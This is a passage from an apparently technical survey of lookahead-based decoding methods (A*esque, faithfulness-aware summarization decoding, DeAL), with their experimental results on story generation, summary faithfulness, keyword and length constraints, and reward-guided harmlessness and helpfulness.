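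Judges preferred the stories with lookahead. The best variant raised the overall rating on the three-point scale from 2.32 to 2.63 for beam search and from 2.15 to 2.47 for sampling. Coherence improved in both cases. Beam-search stories also became slightly more varied, with 43,120 distinct four-word sequences instead of 41,910, while the variety of the sampled stories hardly changed. Agreement among the judges was only about 0.2, lower than in the keyword tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

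Beam search worked best with a beam lookahead, and sampling worked best with a greedy lookahead. Lu and colleagues suspect that a lookahead is most useful when it resembles what the main search will do next. A beam lookahead predicts a beam search well, but it finds more likely continuations than random sampling usually produces.

The stories became both more probable and better, whereas the most probable output in the translation experiments was often empty. Those experiments searched for the single most probable text. A beam of four with a four-token lookahead is far from that extreme, and it mainly avoids words that would leave the model without a good way to continue.

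With or without keywords, A*esque's lookahead uses only probabilities that the language model itself supplies at each position. This makes even a few tokens of lookahead informative, but it also limits the method to constraints that can be written as logical expressions about phrases, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A list of required and forbidden phrases cannot express that a summary must be true to its source. Judging that requires a separate model that reads the text.

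## Lookahead for summaries that stay true to their source

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Language models often write fluent summaries that are unfaithful. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (Sridhar and Visser, 2022) gives an example from a news article about a car accident that involved a tennis star and led to the death of a 78-year-old man. All five summaries from an ordinary beam search reported that the tennis star had died. Newer models still make such errors, and according to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), unsupported content continues to limit the practical use of summarizers.

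Automatic faithfulness metrics compare a summary with its source. Most need a finished text, because a fragment such as "The tennis star has" doesn't yet assert anything that can be checked. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore borrowed the lookahead from A*esque, completing each candidate into a whole summary and scoring that.

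### A learned metric as the heuristic

At each step, the algorithm takes the five most likely next tokens and continues each one with greedy decoding until the summary ends. It scores each candidate as follows:

f(candidate) = log p(prefix and candidate) + λ × h(completed summary, source)

Wan and colleagues chose BS-Fact for h. It is quick to compute and correlates well with human judgements of faithfulness. BS-Fact matches each summary token to the source token with the most similar contextual embedding, then averages the similarities. A summary with an invented name scores lower because nothing in the source closely matches the name.

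BS-Fact scores differ little between summaries, so λ has to be large (25 for one dataset and 55 for the other). In one of Wan and colleagues' illustrations, the model prefers "World" to "British" as the next word, but "World" leads to an unfaithful summary and "British" to a faithful one. If "World" has probability 0.5 and a lookahead score of 0.89, while "British" has probability 0.2 and a lookahead score of 0.91, then with λ = 55 their totals are 48.26 and 48.44. The 0.02 advantage in BS-Fact is enough to rank "British" higher, even though "World" is 2.5 times as probable.

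Wan and colleagues also tried scoring the unfinished summary directly, with no lookahead. On the harder of their two datasets, this reduced the error rate on one metric from 65.4% to 64.1%, while full lookahead reduced it to 60.5%. On the other dataset, scoring without lookahead didn't reduce the rate.

Because the greedy lookaheads run to the end, a search that keeps a single prefix can't produce a summary with a lower BS-Fact score than the greedy one, as with the rollout described earlier. But a higher score doesn't guarantee that the summary is more faithful to its source.

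Reranking is a simpler way to use a metric. It runs beam search as usual, scores the finished summaries and returns the best one. This needs far fewer metric calls, but it can only choose among the summaries that beam search finds. In the tennis example, all five were wrong, so reranking could not have helped. Sridhar and Visser instead used a lookahead and scored it with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. With the entailment score included in the search, all five summaries correctly reported the death of a man.

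### Reranking and lookahead compared

Wan and colleagues used BART, a summarization model with 406 million parameters, on two sets of English news articles. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword the source heavily. CNN/DM's summaries are longer and closer to the source's wording. They compared greedy decoding, beam search with k = 10 and nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

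Besides BS-Fact, they used three faithfulness metrics. FactCC is a classifier trained on summaries with artificial errors. DAE checks the grammatical relations between words and counts a sentence as wrong if the source fails to support any of them. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers that the summary and the source give. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. For DAE, lower is better. These are the XSum results:

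| Decoding method | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors (%) | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 88.6 | 21.0 | 76.2 | 35.0 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 89.3 | 23.5 | 65.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Beam search | 89.5 | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Beam, reranked by BS-Fact | 90.2 | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| Beam, reranked by all four metrics | 89.8 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Greedy with lookahead | 89.7 | 24.2 | 60.5 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
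| Beam with lookahead | 90.8 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 39.2 | 35.3 |
| Beam with lookahead, reranked by all four | 90.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Among the ordinary decoding methods, sampling did worst and beam search generally did best. The sampling results are suspect because BART's scores on XSum were about the same at every nucleus sampling threshold, even at 0.1, where sampling should nearly match greedy decoding. But the order was the same for PEGASUS, a second summarization model without this anomaly, with DAE error rates of 76.2% for sampling, 68.3% for greedy decoding and 66.5% for beam search.

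The fairest comparison between reranking and lookahead uses BS-Fact alone for both. Lookahead reduced beam search's DAE error rate by 13.5 points, while reranking reduced it by 7.2. On CNN/DM, where beam search had an error rate of only 3.3%, reranking lowered it to 3.0% and lookahead to 1.7%. Lookahead also did better on the other three faithfulness metrics on both datasets. These results support steering the search early, before the beam fills with summaries that share the same mistake.

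### Whether the gains are real

A search can raise the metric it maximizes by exploiting that metric's flaws, so improvements on BS-Fact alone would be weak evidence of faithfulness. The lookahead did not use DAE or QuestEval, and both improved clearly. However, FactCC rose by only 0.4 points over beam search on XSum. Reranking by a composite of all four metrics raised it by 17 points, but FactCC was part of the score that selected those summaries. The composite is a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human judgements of faithfulness. Wan and colleagues introduced it because reranking by a single metric tends to overfit to that metric.

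Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, raise the same concern about reranking. They score each summary on whether the source supports it and on how well it agrees with 64 others from the same model. A summary with an invented detail is less likely to be chosen if most of the others lack that detail.

Wan and colleagues also collected human judgements as a check that doesn't depend on the metrics. Crowd workers rated summaries of 200 articles from each dataset, with three judgements per summary. Other workers chose the most and least informative of five summaries of the same article. The informativeness score is the percentage of "most" choices minus the percentage of "least" choices. Reranking in this evaluation uses all four metrics.

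| Decoding method | XSum: no factual error (%) | XSum: informativeness | CNN/DM: no factual error (%) | CNN/DM: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0 | −20.5 | 81.5 | −23.8 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 3.0 | 92.5 | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 1.8 | 98.0 | 8.5 |
| Beam, reranked | 49.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 | −2.8 |
| Beam with lookahead | 56.5 | 17.7 | 98.5 | 31.0 |

Out of 200 XSum summaries, lookahead produced 26 more error-free ones than beam search and 14 more than reranking. The lead over reranking is less certain, given the sample size and the judges' agreement of 0.57. Even with lookahead, more than four in ten XSum summaries contained a factual error. On CNN/DM, beam search left almost no room for improvement.

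Workers rated the lookahead summaries the most informative on both datasets, even though these summaries had a lower ROUGE-L than those from ordinary beam search. ROUGE-L fell partly because more than 70% of XSum's human-written summaries contain information that the article doesn't support, so a summary that avoids such additions overlaps less with them. The workers' agreement on informativeness was weak, at 0.32 for XSum and 0.22 for CNN/DM.

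Sridhar and Visser's results are less encouraging. Their lookahead scored below plain beam search on all four automatic metrics on CNN/DM, but improved some of them on XSum. In a test on just 50 articles, four human judges rated the faithfulness of its summaries at 3.48 out of 5, against 3.37 for beam search.

### More copying from the source

A summarizer can become more faithful simply by copying sentences from the article. Copying also raises the BS-Fact score, since a copied word has a near-perfect match in the source. Wan and colleagues therefore used a metric called MINT to measure abstractiveness, or how much a summary uses its own wording. On the 200 XSum articles, the share of error-free summaries rose by 30% relative to beam search, while abstractiveness fell by 7%.

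They conclude that the gain in faithfulness far outweighs the loss of abstractiveness. But the summaries did become more extractive, and because the two percentages are on different scales, we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from copying. On XSum, a variant of the heuristic that weights BS-Fact at 0.75 and MINT at 0.25 recovered some abstractiveness but lost a little faithfulness.

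### Training a model on the searched summaries

Completing five candidates at every step is slow, so Wan and colleagues tried to build the benefit into the model through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output. Their teacher and student are the same size. The teacher writes summaries of the training articles with lookahead or reranking. The student starts from a BART model not yet trained to summarize and learns from two target summaries per article, the human-written one and the teacher's, with equal weight. After training, it uses plain greedy decoding.

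The table gives the results on XSum. Both teachers used BS-Fact alone, and the lookahead teacher scored slightly worse than the corresponding system in the earlier comparison.

| Model | DAE errors (%) | QuestEval | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy | 65.4 | 36.5 | 0.39 |
| Reranking teacher | 56.3 | 38.0 | 0.77 |
| Its student, greedy | 58.8 | 37.5 | 0.47 |
| Lookahead teacher | 52.5 | 38.7 | 3.00 |
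| Its student, greedy | 58.0 | 37.9 | 0.49 |

The lookahead student kept 57% of its teacher's improvement on DAE and 62% on QuestEval, in about a sixth of the time. But it was barely better than the reranking student, so most of the lookahead teacher's advantage did not transfer to its student. The lookahead teacher also took 10 hours on eight GPUs to generate the training summaries, compared with 3 hours for reranking.

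Wan and colleagues then repeated the process with reranking, using each student as the next teacher. The second student had a DAE error rate of 54.0%, below the original teacher's. The fifth student's rate was 45.9%, lower than that of beam search with lookahead, even though the student used only greedy decoding. Over the five rounds, ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 to 33.6. Because every round selects for BS-Fact, repetition could also reinforce that metric's bias toward copying. The human judges did not evaluate any of the students.

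### Results on newer models

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 paper, reran the lookahead on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They scored the completed summaries with an entailment model instead of BS-Fact. To evaluate the results, they used a separate fact-checking model and counted the share of summary sentences that it classified as supported. On XSum:

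| Model and decoding method | Supported sentences (%) | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 66.7 | 1.7 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 114.1 |
| 1B, scoring the unfinished summary | 74.8 | 4.8 |
| 3B, ordinary | 76.2 | 3.1 |

Lookahead again improved faithfulness, by the same 4.2 points on CNN/DM. But switching to the three-billion-parameter model improved it more and was about 37 times faster.

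Harary and colleagues argue that lookahead often penalizes a prefix that could still lead to a faithful summary, because the error may be only in the continuation, which the search will discard anyway. They instead ask whether any sensible completion of the prefix would be faithful. This is close to the role of an A* heuristic, which should estimate the best possible completion rather than one sample. Lookahead can still provide a useful warning when a prefix is true so far but the model is likely to finish it with a false claim.

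Their alternative works where Wan and colleagues' test on unfinished summaries failed, largely because it uses an entailment model trained specifically on such fragments. Scoring the prefix with the lookahead's entailment model, which was trained only on complete texts, gave 72.4% on XSum. With an eight-billion-parameter generator, that model made the summaries less faithful than ordinary decoding did.

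The ranking of ordinary decoding methods also holds on a newer model. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on XSum. On AlignScore, another automatic faithfulness metric, beam search scored 86.1, greedy decoding 83.6 and random sampling 67.3. Yet conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), and lookahead helped much less without it in the 2023 experiments.

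Later work also trains models on their own decoded summaries, but without lookahead. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, generate summaries with different decoding methods and train the model to prefer the beam-search summary in every pair. Ye and colleagues instead score two similar summaries with two metrics and keep the pair only if the same summary scores higher on both. Training on these pairs raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 86.6, but Llama's only from 86.1 to 88.7. With a single metric, Llama's score fell in three of four XSum settings.

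The more faithful summaries were not always judged better overall. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the quality of XSum summaries, it chose the trained Llama's summary over the original model's only 42% of the time. The summaries it chose contained more detail, some of which the trained models had left out to avoid errors.

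## DeAL with keyword and length constraints

A*esque's lookahead works only for phrases, and Wan and colleagues used theirs only to make summaries more faithful. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025), short for decoding-time alignment, extends the same kind of search to any function that scores a text, from a trained reward model to a few lines of code that count words. Huang and colleagues tried both, but keyword and length limits are easier to judge because a program can check exactly whether an output meets them. The paper appeared at ACL in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 version.

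### The prompt as the start of the search

In DeAL, as in A*esque, the states are prefixes, and each action adds a token. A task reward measures how well the text does what the user asked, such as summarizing an article. An alignment reward measures how well it meets a further requirement, such as a limit of ten words. The search scores only the alignment reward separately, and relies on the language model's probabilities to keep the text on task.

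The prompt is the start state, and Huang and colleagues treat its wording as a search setting. For summaries, they split the prompt into a task instruction, which asks for a summary, and an alignment instruction, which asks for one sentence of at most ten words. Leaving out the alignment instruction changes the start state and therefore the probability of every token that might follow. In the keyword task, the two instructions are the same, because asking for a sentence with certain words already states the constraint.

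Two older techniques, prompting and reranking, are special cases of this framework. Adding an instruction to the prompt and decoding as usual changes only the start state. Reranking keeps the start state and applies the alignment score only to complete texts. DeAL applies the score at every token, with or without the instruction in the prompt.

### How DeAL chooses a token

At each step, DeAL takes the k most likely next tokens and continues each one with greedy decoding for d tokens or until the text ends. It scores the resulting texts and keeps the candidate with the highest value of

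f(candidate) = log p(prefix and candidate) + λ × h(prefix, candidate and lookahead)

DeAL then discards the lookaheads and repeats the procedure from the longer prefix. All k candidates share the same prefix, so the first term differs between them only because of the new token's probability.

Suppose the summary may have at most ten words and so far reads "The bridge". The score h is 1 if the completed summary fits the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and k and λ are both 3. All numbers are invented.

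| Candidate | Probability | Completed summary | Words | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over | 0.50 | The bridge over the river will close for six months while engineers repair it. | 14 | −0.69 |
| will | 0.30 | The bridge will close on Monday for repairs that will take six months. | 13 | −1.20 |
| closes | 0.10 | The bridge closes on Monday for six months. | 8 | −2.30 + 3 = 0.70 |

The search chooses "closes", although "over" is five times as likely. When the score is 0 or 1, a candidate that passes beats one that fails as long as the failing one is less than e^λ times as likely. That factor is about 20 for λ = 3. With λ = 1 it is about 2.7, so the search would have chosen "over".

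Although the paper calls this A* search, the experiments follow a single path without a queue, so the search permanently discards "over" and "will".

With a single path, DeAL still meets a pass-or-fail constraint whenever the greedy output does, provided its greedy lookaheads reach the end of the text. The lookahead length d was 32 in both of Huang and colleagues' experiments, which is enough to reach the end of most one-sentence texts.

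### Scoring the words in the lookahead

Unlike A*esque, DeAL scores only the words in the lookahead, so a keyword that is the second choice at every position earns nothing.

In return, DeAL can use requirements that A*esque can't express. A limit of "at most ten words" can't be written as a list of phrases, but a program can check it by counting the words in a text, without access to probabilities. The approach also suits newer models better than it would have suited an untuned GPT-2. Huang and colleagues used models that had learned to follow instructions, and they named the keywords in the prompt. Greedy continuations from such a model often contain most of the keywords, so there are matches to score.

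Checking the text also requires longer lookaheads than the five to seven tokens A*esque uses, because the lookahead must be long enough for the keywords to appear or for the summary to exceed its limit. At the start of a ten-word summary, for example, five tokens are too few to tell whether it will fit.

### When no lookahead passes

The bridge example worked because one lookahead passed. If none passes, an all-or-nothing score gives every candidate the same h, so the search picks the most likely token. In the next example, the keywords are "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and the text so far is "A". The numbers are again invented, with k = 3 and λ = 5. The last column replaces the all-or-nothing score with the share of keywords found.

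| Candidate | Probability | Completed sentence | Keywords | f, all-or-nothing | f, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | A dog runs across the park. | 1 of 4 | −0.69 | 0.56 |
| man | 0.30 | A man walks his dog on the beach. | 1 of 4 | −1.20 | 0.05 |
| boy | 0.10 | A boy throws a frisbee to his dog. | 3 of 4 | −2.30 | 1.45 |

With the all-or-nothing score, the search chooses "dog", as greedy decoding would. Raising λ makes no difference, because λ multiplies a score of zero. With partial credit, the search chooses "boy". When it later reaches the end of that sentence, the candidates may include a comma as an alternative to the full stop, and the comma may lead to "A boy throws a frisbee to his dog, who catches it", which contains all four keywords.

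The all-or-nothing search could not have found the sentence about the boy. Until a lookahead passes, the search reproduces the greedy text token by token, so each alternative it examines is the greedy text with one token replaced and the rest regenerated from there. A twelve-token sentence with k = 10 has 108 such alternatives, and if none passes, the search returns the greedy sentence. The sentence about the boy needs two changes to the greedy text, "boy" for "dog" and later a comma for the full stop, and neither change passes on its own.

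Partial credit lets the search reach a solution in stages, but it can also favor a candidate that includes three keywords early and leaves no natural place for the fourth, like the question about imperialism that NeuroLogic ended too soon. With a single path, DeAL can't go back and try a different opening.

A length limit can also give partial credit, for example by penalizing each word over ten. This helps distinguish lookaheads that end at 14, 13 and 11 words. It helps little if none of them ends within d tokens, because then they all have roughly the same number of words, regardless of which would have stopped first.

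### More sentences with all their keywords

Huang and colleagues tested keyword constraints on CommonGen with k = 10 and d = 32, using Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Dolly-3B. All three are instruction-tuned models from 2023 and well behind current ones. The table gives hard coverage, which counts only sentences that contain every keyword.

| Model | Prompt alone (%) | Prompt and DeAL (%) | Reduction in failures (%) |
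|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62 | 80 | 47 |
| MPT-7B | 71 | 85 | 48 |
| Dolly-3B | 30 | 51 | 30 |

DeAL nearly halved failures for the two larger models but reduced Dolly's by less than a third. This is consistent with how the search works. When a model's output already includes most of the keywords, a small change is enough to include the rest, and a few lookaheads are likely to find it. Before the search, Dolly's output was more often far from including them all.

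DeAL's gains are large, but the results don't show that it is the best search for keywords. A*esque's soft coverage of 97.1% with an untuned GPT-2 implies a hard coverage of at least 85%, which is as high as DeAL's best result, though GPT-2 is about a ninth the size of DeAL's model. The comparison is rough because the test items probably differ. A*esque's had four or five keywords, whereas all the examples that Huang and colleagues print have three. Still, A*esque's beam and its use of probabilities were clear advantages on this task.

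In one printed example, the keywords were "cat", "couch" and "pet". Falcon alone described a cat purring on a couch and left out "pet". With DeAL, it wrote that the cat felt "loved and cared for by the pet owner", which includes the word, though the keyword list more likely called for someone petting a cat. Huang and colleagues accepted different forms of a keyword, as CommonGen does, but this kind of check doesn't test whether the word plays the intended part in the scene.

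Given the keywords "field", "look" and "stand", Dolly wrote "The field is beautiful today." With DeAL, it wrote "A field full of flowers looks beautiful", which adds a second keyword but still lacks the third. This improves soft coverage but not hard coverage, which requires all three keywords.

### Ten-word summaries

The length test used 176 articles from XSum, the BBC news dataset from the summarization experiments. Huang and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most ten words, counted words by splitting on spaces, and set k to 5 and d to 32.

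| Model | Within the limit, prompt alone (%) | Within the limit, prompt and DeAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16 | 73 |
| MPT-7B | 3 | 53 |

These models rarely met the length limit when only the prompt enforced it. MPT met it for about five of the 176 articles with the prompt alone and about 93 with DeAL. The improvement is much larger than for keywords, perhaps because a sentence can end early in many places, while a missing keyword can be added only where it makes sense.

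A simpler remedy is to generate several summaries and keep one that fits. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) proposes such a sample filter, among other methods that need no access to a model's internals. If a random summary from Falcon fits 16% of the time, ten independent samples include one that fits for at most 83% of the articles. For MPT, at 3%, the maximum is 26%. These are rough upper bounds, because they assume that all articles are equally hard. Filtering ten samples might therefore rival DeAL for Falcon but not for MPT, whose summaries are so rarely short enough that the search has to steer towards a short one from the start.

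### Search can't choose what the model doesn't propose

Huang and colleagues also ran DeAL without the alignment instruction. They prompted only for a summary and relied on the search alone to enforce the limit. All the quality ratings fell, and faithfulness fell most. Falcon's faithfulness score fell from 0.79 to 0.48.

They attribute this to the candidate tokens. Instruction-tuned models tend to write long summaries, and unless the prompt asks for brevity, none of the five most likely tokens leads to a good ten-word summary. The search can rank five long summaries, but it can't produce a short one that isn't among them. It can still meet the limit by choosing an odd token or an early full stop, but this may make the summary less accurate.

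One of the printed examples uses an article about a wall hanging in honour of Rob Donn, a poet born in 1714. With only the prompt to limit its length, Falcon wrote a 26-word summary. DeAL without the length instruction produced the eight-word "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver", which meets the limit but gives the poet's birth year as the year of his death. With both the instruction and DeAL, the summary was "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work", which is short and correct.

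Another example summarizes a story about a man who died after a lifeboat crew pulled him from the sea. The prompt alone gave a 19-word summary and DeAL alone gave a 15-word one, both over the limit. Together they gave "Dead man pulled from water by RNLI's Lifeboat", which, like a headline, omits articles and auxiliary verbs. When the model is generating an ordinary sentence, "Dead" is unlikely to be among its five most probable openings. Asking for ten words in the prompt makes such an opening more probable, so the search can pick it.

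A larger k would let the search consider more openings. Huang and colleagues note that a wide enough search with long lookaheads can force a model into any behaviour, though this takes more computation. But a wide search also finds bad outputs that score well, such as a one-word summary that meets a ten-word limit. The instruction in the prompt is the better remedy because it makes the model likely to write good short summaries.

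Summaries can include unsupported claims even when the prompt and search are combined. From a report on a race in which competitors carry a partner over haystacks, MPT with both produced "UK married couple wins world's most unusual race". The article calls the winners partners but doesn't say that they are married or how unusual the race is. A word count doesn't detect such additions, so a summary that has to be both short and faithful needs a second score.

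### Newer models with the prompt alone

How much search could add today depends on how well current models meet such limits without it. For long texts, they come much closer than Falcon or MPT did. In *BeLLMan* (2025), models summarized 100 research papers at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models in a family generally kept closer to the target, and GPT-4o was closest of all. Adding the word "exactly" to the request brought the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 noticeably closer to the target length.

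Models still struggle to write an exact number of words, even when the number is small. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only 49.5% of the answers had the right number. The average error was 0.71 words over all answers, or about 1.4 words for those that missed. An upper limit of ten words is easier to meet, since a model can aim for eight and still pass if it is off by one or two. The models also had little chance to prepare their answers. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't draft an answer and count the words first.

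The prompt, which serves as the start state, still has a large effect on these models. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", the success rate fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. The second wording's length and negation don't fully explain the drop, because in a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive instruction lowered the rate from 54.9% to 36.7%. A search that starts from the worse wording has to make up the difference with lookaheads, whereas rewording the prompt requires no extra search.

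Keywords are now the easier of the two constraints. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with up to 20 requirements per prompt. The models scored from about 0.88 to 0.99 out of 1 for following the instruction to use given keywords. These scores suggest that a lookahead for a handful of keywords has less left to correct, but they don't show how the same models would have done on Huang and colleagues' task, because a single CommonGen sentence leaves far less room for a keyword than an email does.

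Prompting fails when a text must meet too many requirements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, including a word-count range, a fixed closing sentence and long lists of required and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that met them all.

A lookahead with an all-or-nothing score would also struggle with 80 rules. If each rule held in a lookahead with probability 0.95, independently of the others, only about 1.7% of lookaheads would meet all 80. At most steps, no candidate would pass, and the search would fall back on the model's own choice. A score based on the share of rules met could still guide the search. However, DeAL needs the probabilities of the next tokens, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues observed that no commercial provider gave full access to them.

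## DeAL with harmlessness and helpfulness rewards

Huang and colleagues use a reward model as DeAL's heuristic for qualities such as harmlessness, which a simple program can't check the way it can count the words in a summary. Developers more often use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DeAL instead uses the reward model to choose between candidates during generation, leaving the language model unchanged.

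Huang and colleagues argue that DeAL suits rules that people disagree about. A user who wants different behavior can swap the reward model instead of retraining the language model. A company can also enforce rules that it doesn't want to share with the language model's developer, for example because its reward model was trained on confidential data.

### How a reward model scores a lookahead

A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answers get higher scores. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores r gives the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

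P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 3 points means a chance of about 95%.

Huang and colleagues trained three reward models on comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. One was trained on the harmlessness part, one on the helpfulness part, and one, the joint reward, on all the data. Each started from OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as MPT-7B, the model whose answers they score. The search has to score a lookahead for every candidate at every step, so a small reward model keeps the compute manageable.

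DeAL uses the same selection rule as for keywords, with the reward model's score as h. Suppose a user asks "How can I buy stolen goods?", and the search considers three candidates for the first token, with λ = 1. The first and last answers below resemble ones in Huang and colleagues' paper, while the middle answer and all the numbers are invented.

| First token | Probability | Completed answer | Harmlessness score | f |
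|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.60 | You can buy stolen goods from a variety of sources. | −1.5 | −0.51 − 1.5 = −2.01 |
| Buying | 0.15 | Buying stolen goods is risky, so be careful. | −0.2 | −1.90 − 0.2 = −2.10 |
| It | 0.10 | It is illegal to buy stolen goods. | 1.5 | −2.30 + 1.5 = −0.80 |

The search starts the answer with "It", although "You" is six times as likely under the language model. The last answer's 3-point lead over the first means that, according to the reward model, people would prefer it by odds of 20 to 1. With λ = 1, these odds outweigh the 6 to 1 odds in favor of "You".

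Only differences between scores affect the choice, so adding 10 to every harmlessness score would not change it. Doubling every harmlessness score would have the same effect as doubling λ, so a good value of λ for one reward model may be far too high or too low for another.

The lookahead also lets the reward model score a text closer to those it was trained on. According to *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, reward models trained on full texts are not compatible with scoring partial texts.

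### Human ratings on MPT-7B

Huang and colleagues tested the three rewards on MPT-7B, which had not gone through RLHF and often answered harmful questions. Human annotators rated the harmlessness of its answers on HarmfulQ and HH-RLHF's harmless test set, and their helpfulness on HH-RLHF's helpful test set. HarmfulQ is separate from the reward models' training data and contains only malicious questions, whereas conversations in the harmless test set often call for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

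The table compares DeAL with a safety prompt, which tells the model to be a responsible assistant, and with beam search reranked by a reward model. Each figure is the share of answers the annotators judged harmless or helpful.

| Method | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, reranked for harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
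| Beam search, reranked for helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| DeAL, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the harmlessness reward, DeAL's answers to HarmfulQ were all harmless, while more than a third of the answers with a safety prompt were harmful. This reward also lowered helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.23. The helpfulness reward produced the most helpful answers on ordinary questions but the most harmful ones on HarmfulQ, where helping the user often means helping with harm. The joint reward matched the harmlessness reward on HarmfulQ and doubled the unsteered model's helpfulness.

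In the 2024 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues don't state how many answers the annotators rated, but every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/30, rounded to two decimals. For example, 0.43 is 13/30 and 0.63 is 19/30. The annotators therefore probably rated 30 answers for each figure, which gives most figures a 95% margin of error of roughly ±15 points. Even if all 30 answers were harmless, the true rate could be as low as 88%.

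Some of the differences are large enough to trust anyway. If DeAL and the safety prompt were equally safe on HarmfulQ, a gap of 30 to 19 would be very unlikely. The same is true of the 23-to-7 gap in helpful answers between the two single-purpose rewards. But the drop in helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.23 is a difference of only three answers, and the joint reward leads the safety prompt in helpfulness by only two. On HH-RLHF's harmless set, the joint reward produced 20 harmless answers and the safety prompt 13, which suggests an improvement but could be chance.

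### Why reranking did badly

Reranking for harmlessness scored 0.40 on HarmfulQ, no better than the unsteered model, while DeAL scored 1.00 with the same reward model. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to steering away from bad answers early, because good ones are harder to find late in generation. This is plausible for refusals, since a single token at the start can determine whether the model refuses, but once an answer begins "You can buy", few likely continuations turn it into a refusal.

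But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the reranker could choose only from the answers beam search had kept. These are often nearly identical, like the five summaries about the tennis star, and they tend to be short.

In one of the printed conversations, a user with oily skin says they will try the suggestions they have received. Ordinary decoding added a recommendation for a gentle face wash and a moisturizer, and the reward model gave this answer the highest helpfulness score. DeAL also returned the recommendation, but the reranker returned "Good luck!" Since a reranker returns the highest-scoring text on its list, the recommendation can't have been on the list. Adding the answer from ordinary decoding to the list would have fixed this case without any lookahead.

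DeAL also scores far more texts with the reward model than reranking does. For a 30-token answer with five candidates per step, DeAL scores 150 lookaheads, while a reranker with a beam of five scores five answers. Some of DeAL's advantage may come from these extra attempts.

A better test of timing would compare DeAL with best-of-N, which draws N complete answers independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. If every sample had a 0.43 chance of being harmless, ten samples would include a harmless one for more than 99% of questions. The real figure would be lower because a model may answer some questions harmfully almost every time. The reward model would also have to give a harmless sample the highest reward. Even so, a beam reranker's failure is weak evidence that best-of-N would fail too.

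### Mixing the two rewards

The joint reward fixes one balance between harmlessness and helpfulness when it is trained. To let users set the balance themselves, Huang and colleagues also combined the two single-purpose rewards in a weighted sum:

h = w₁ × harmlessness score + w₂ × helpfulness score

They tried five pairs of weights on MPT-7B:

| Harmlessness weight, helpfulness weight | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
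|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25, 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The 0.50 in the fourth row is probably a misprint for 0.75, the weight in the paper's printed examples. No whole number of ratings out of 30 gives 0.34 or 0.48, but 10 and 14 out of 29 do, so a rating may have been missing.

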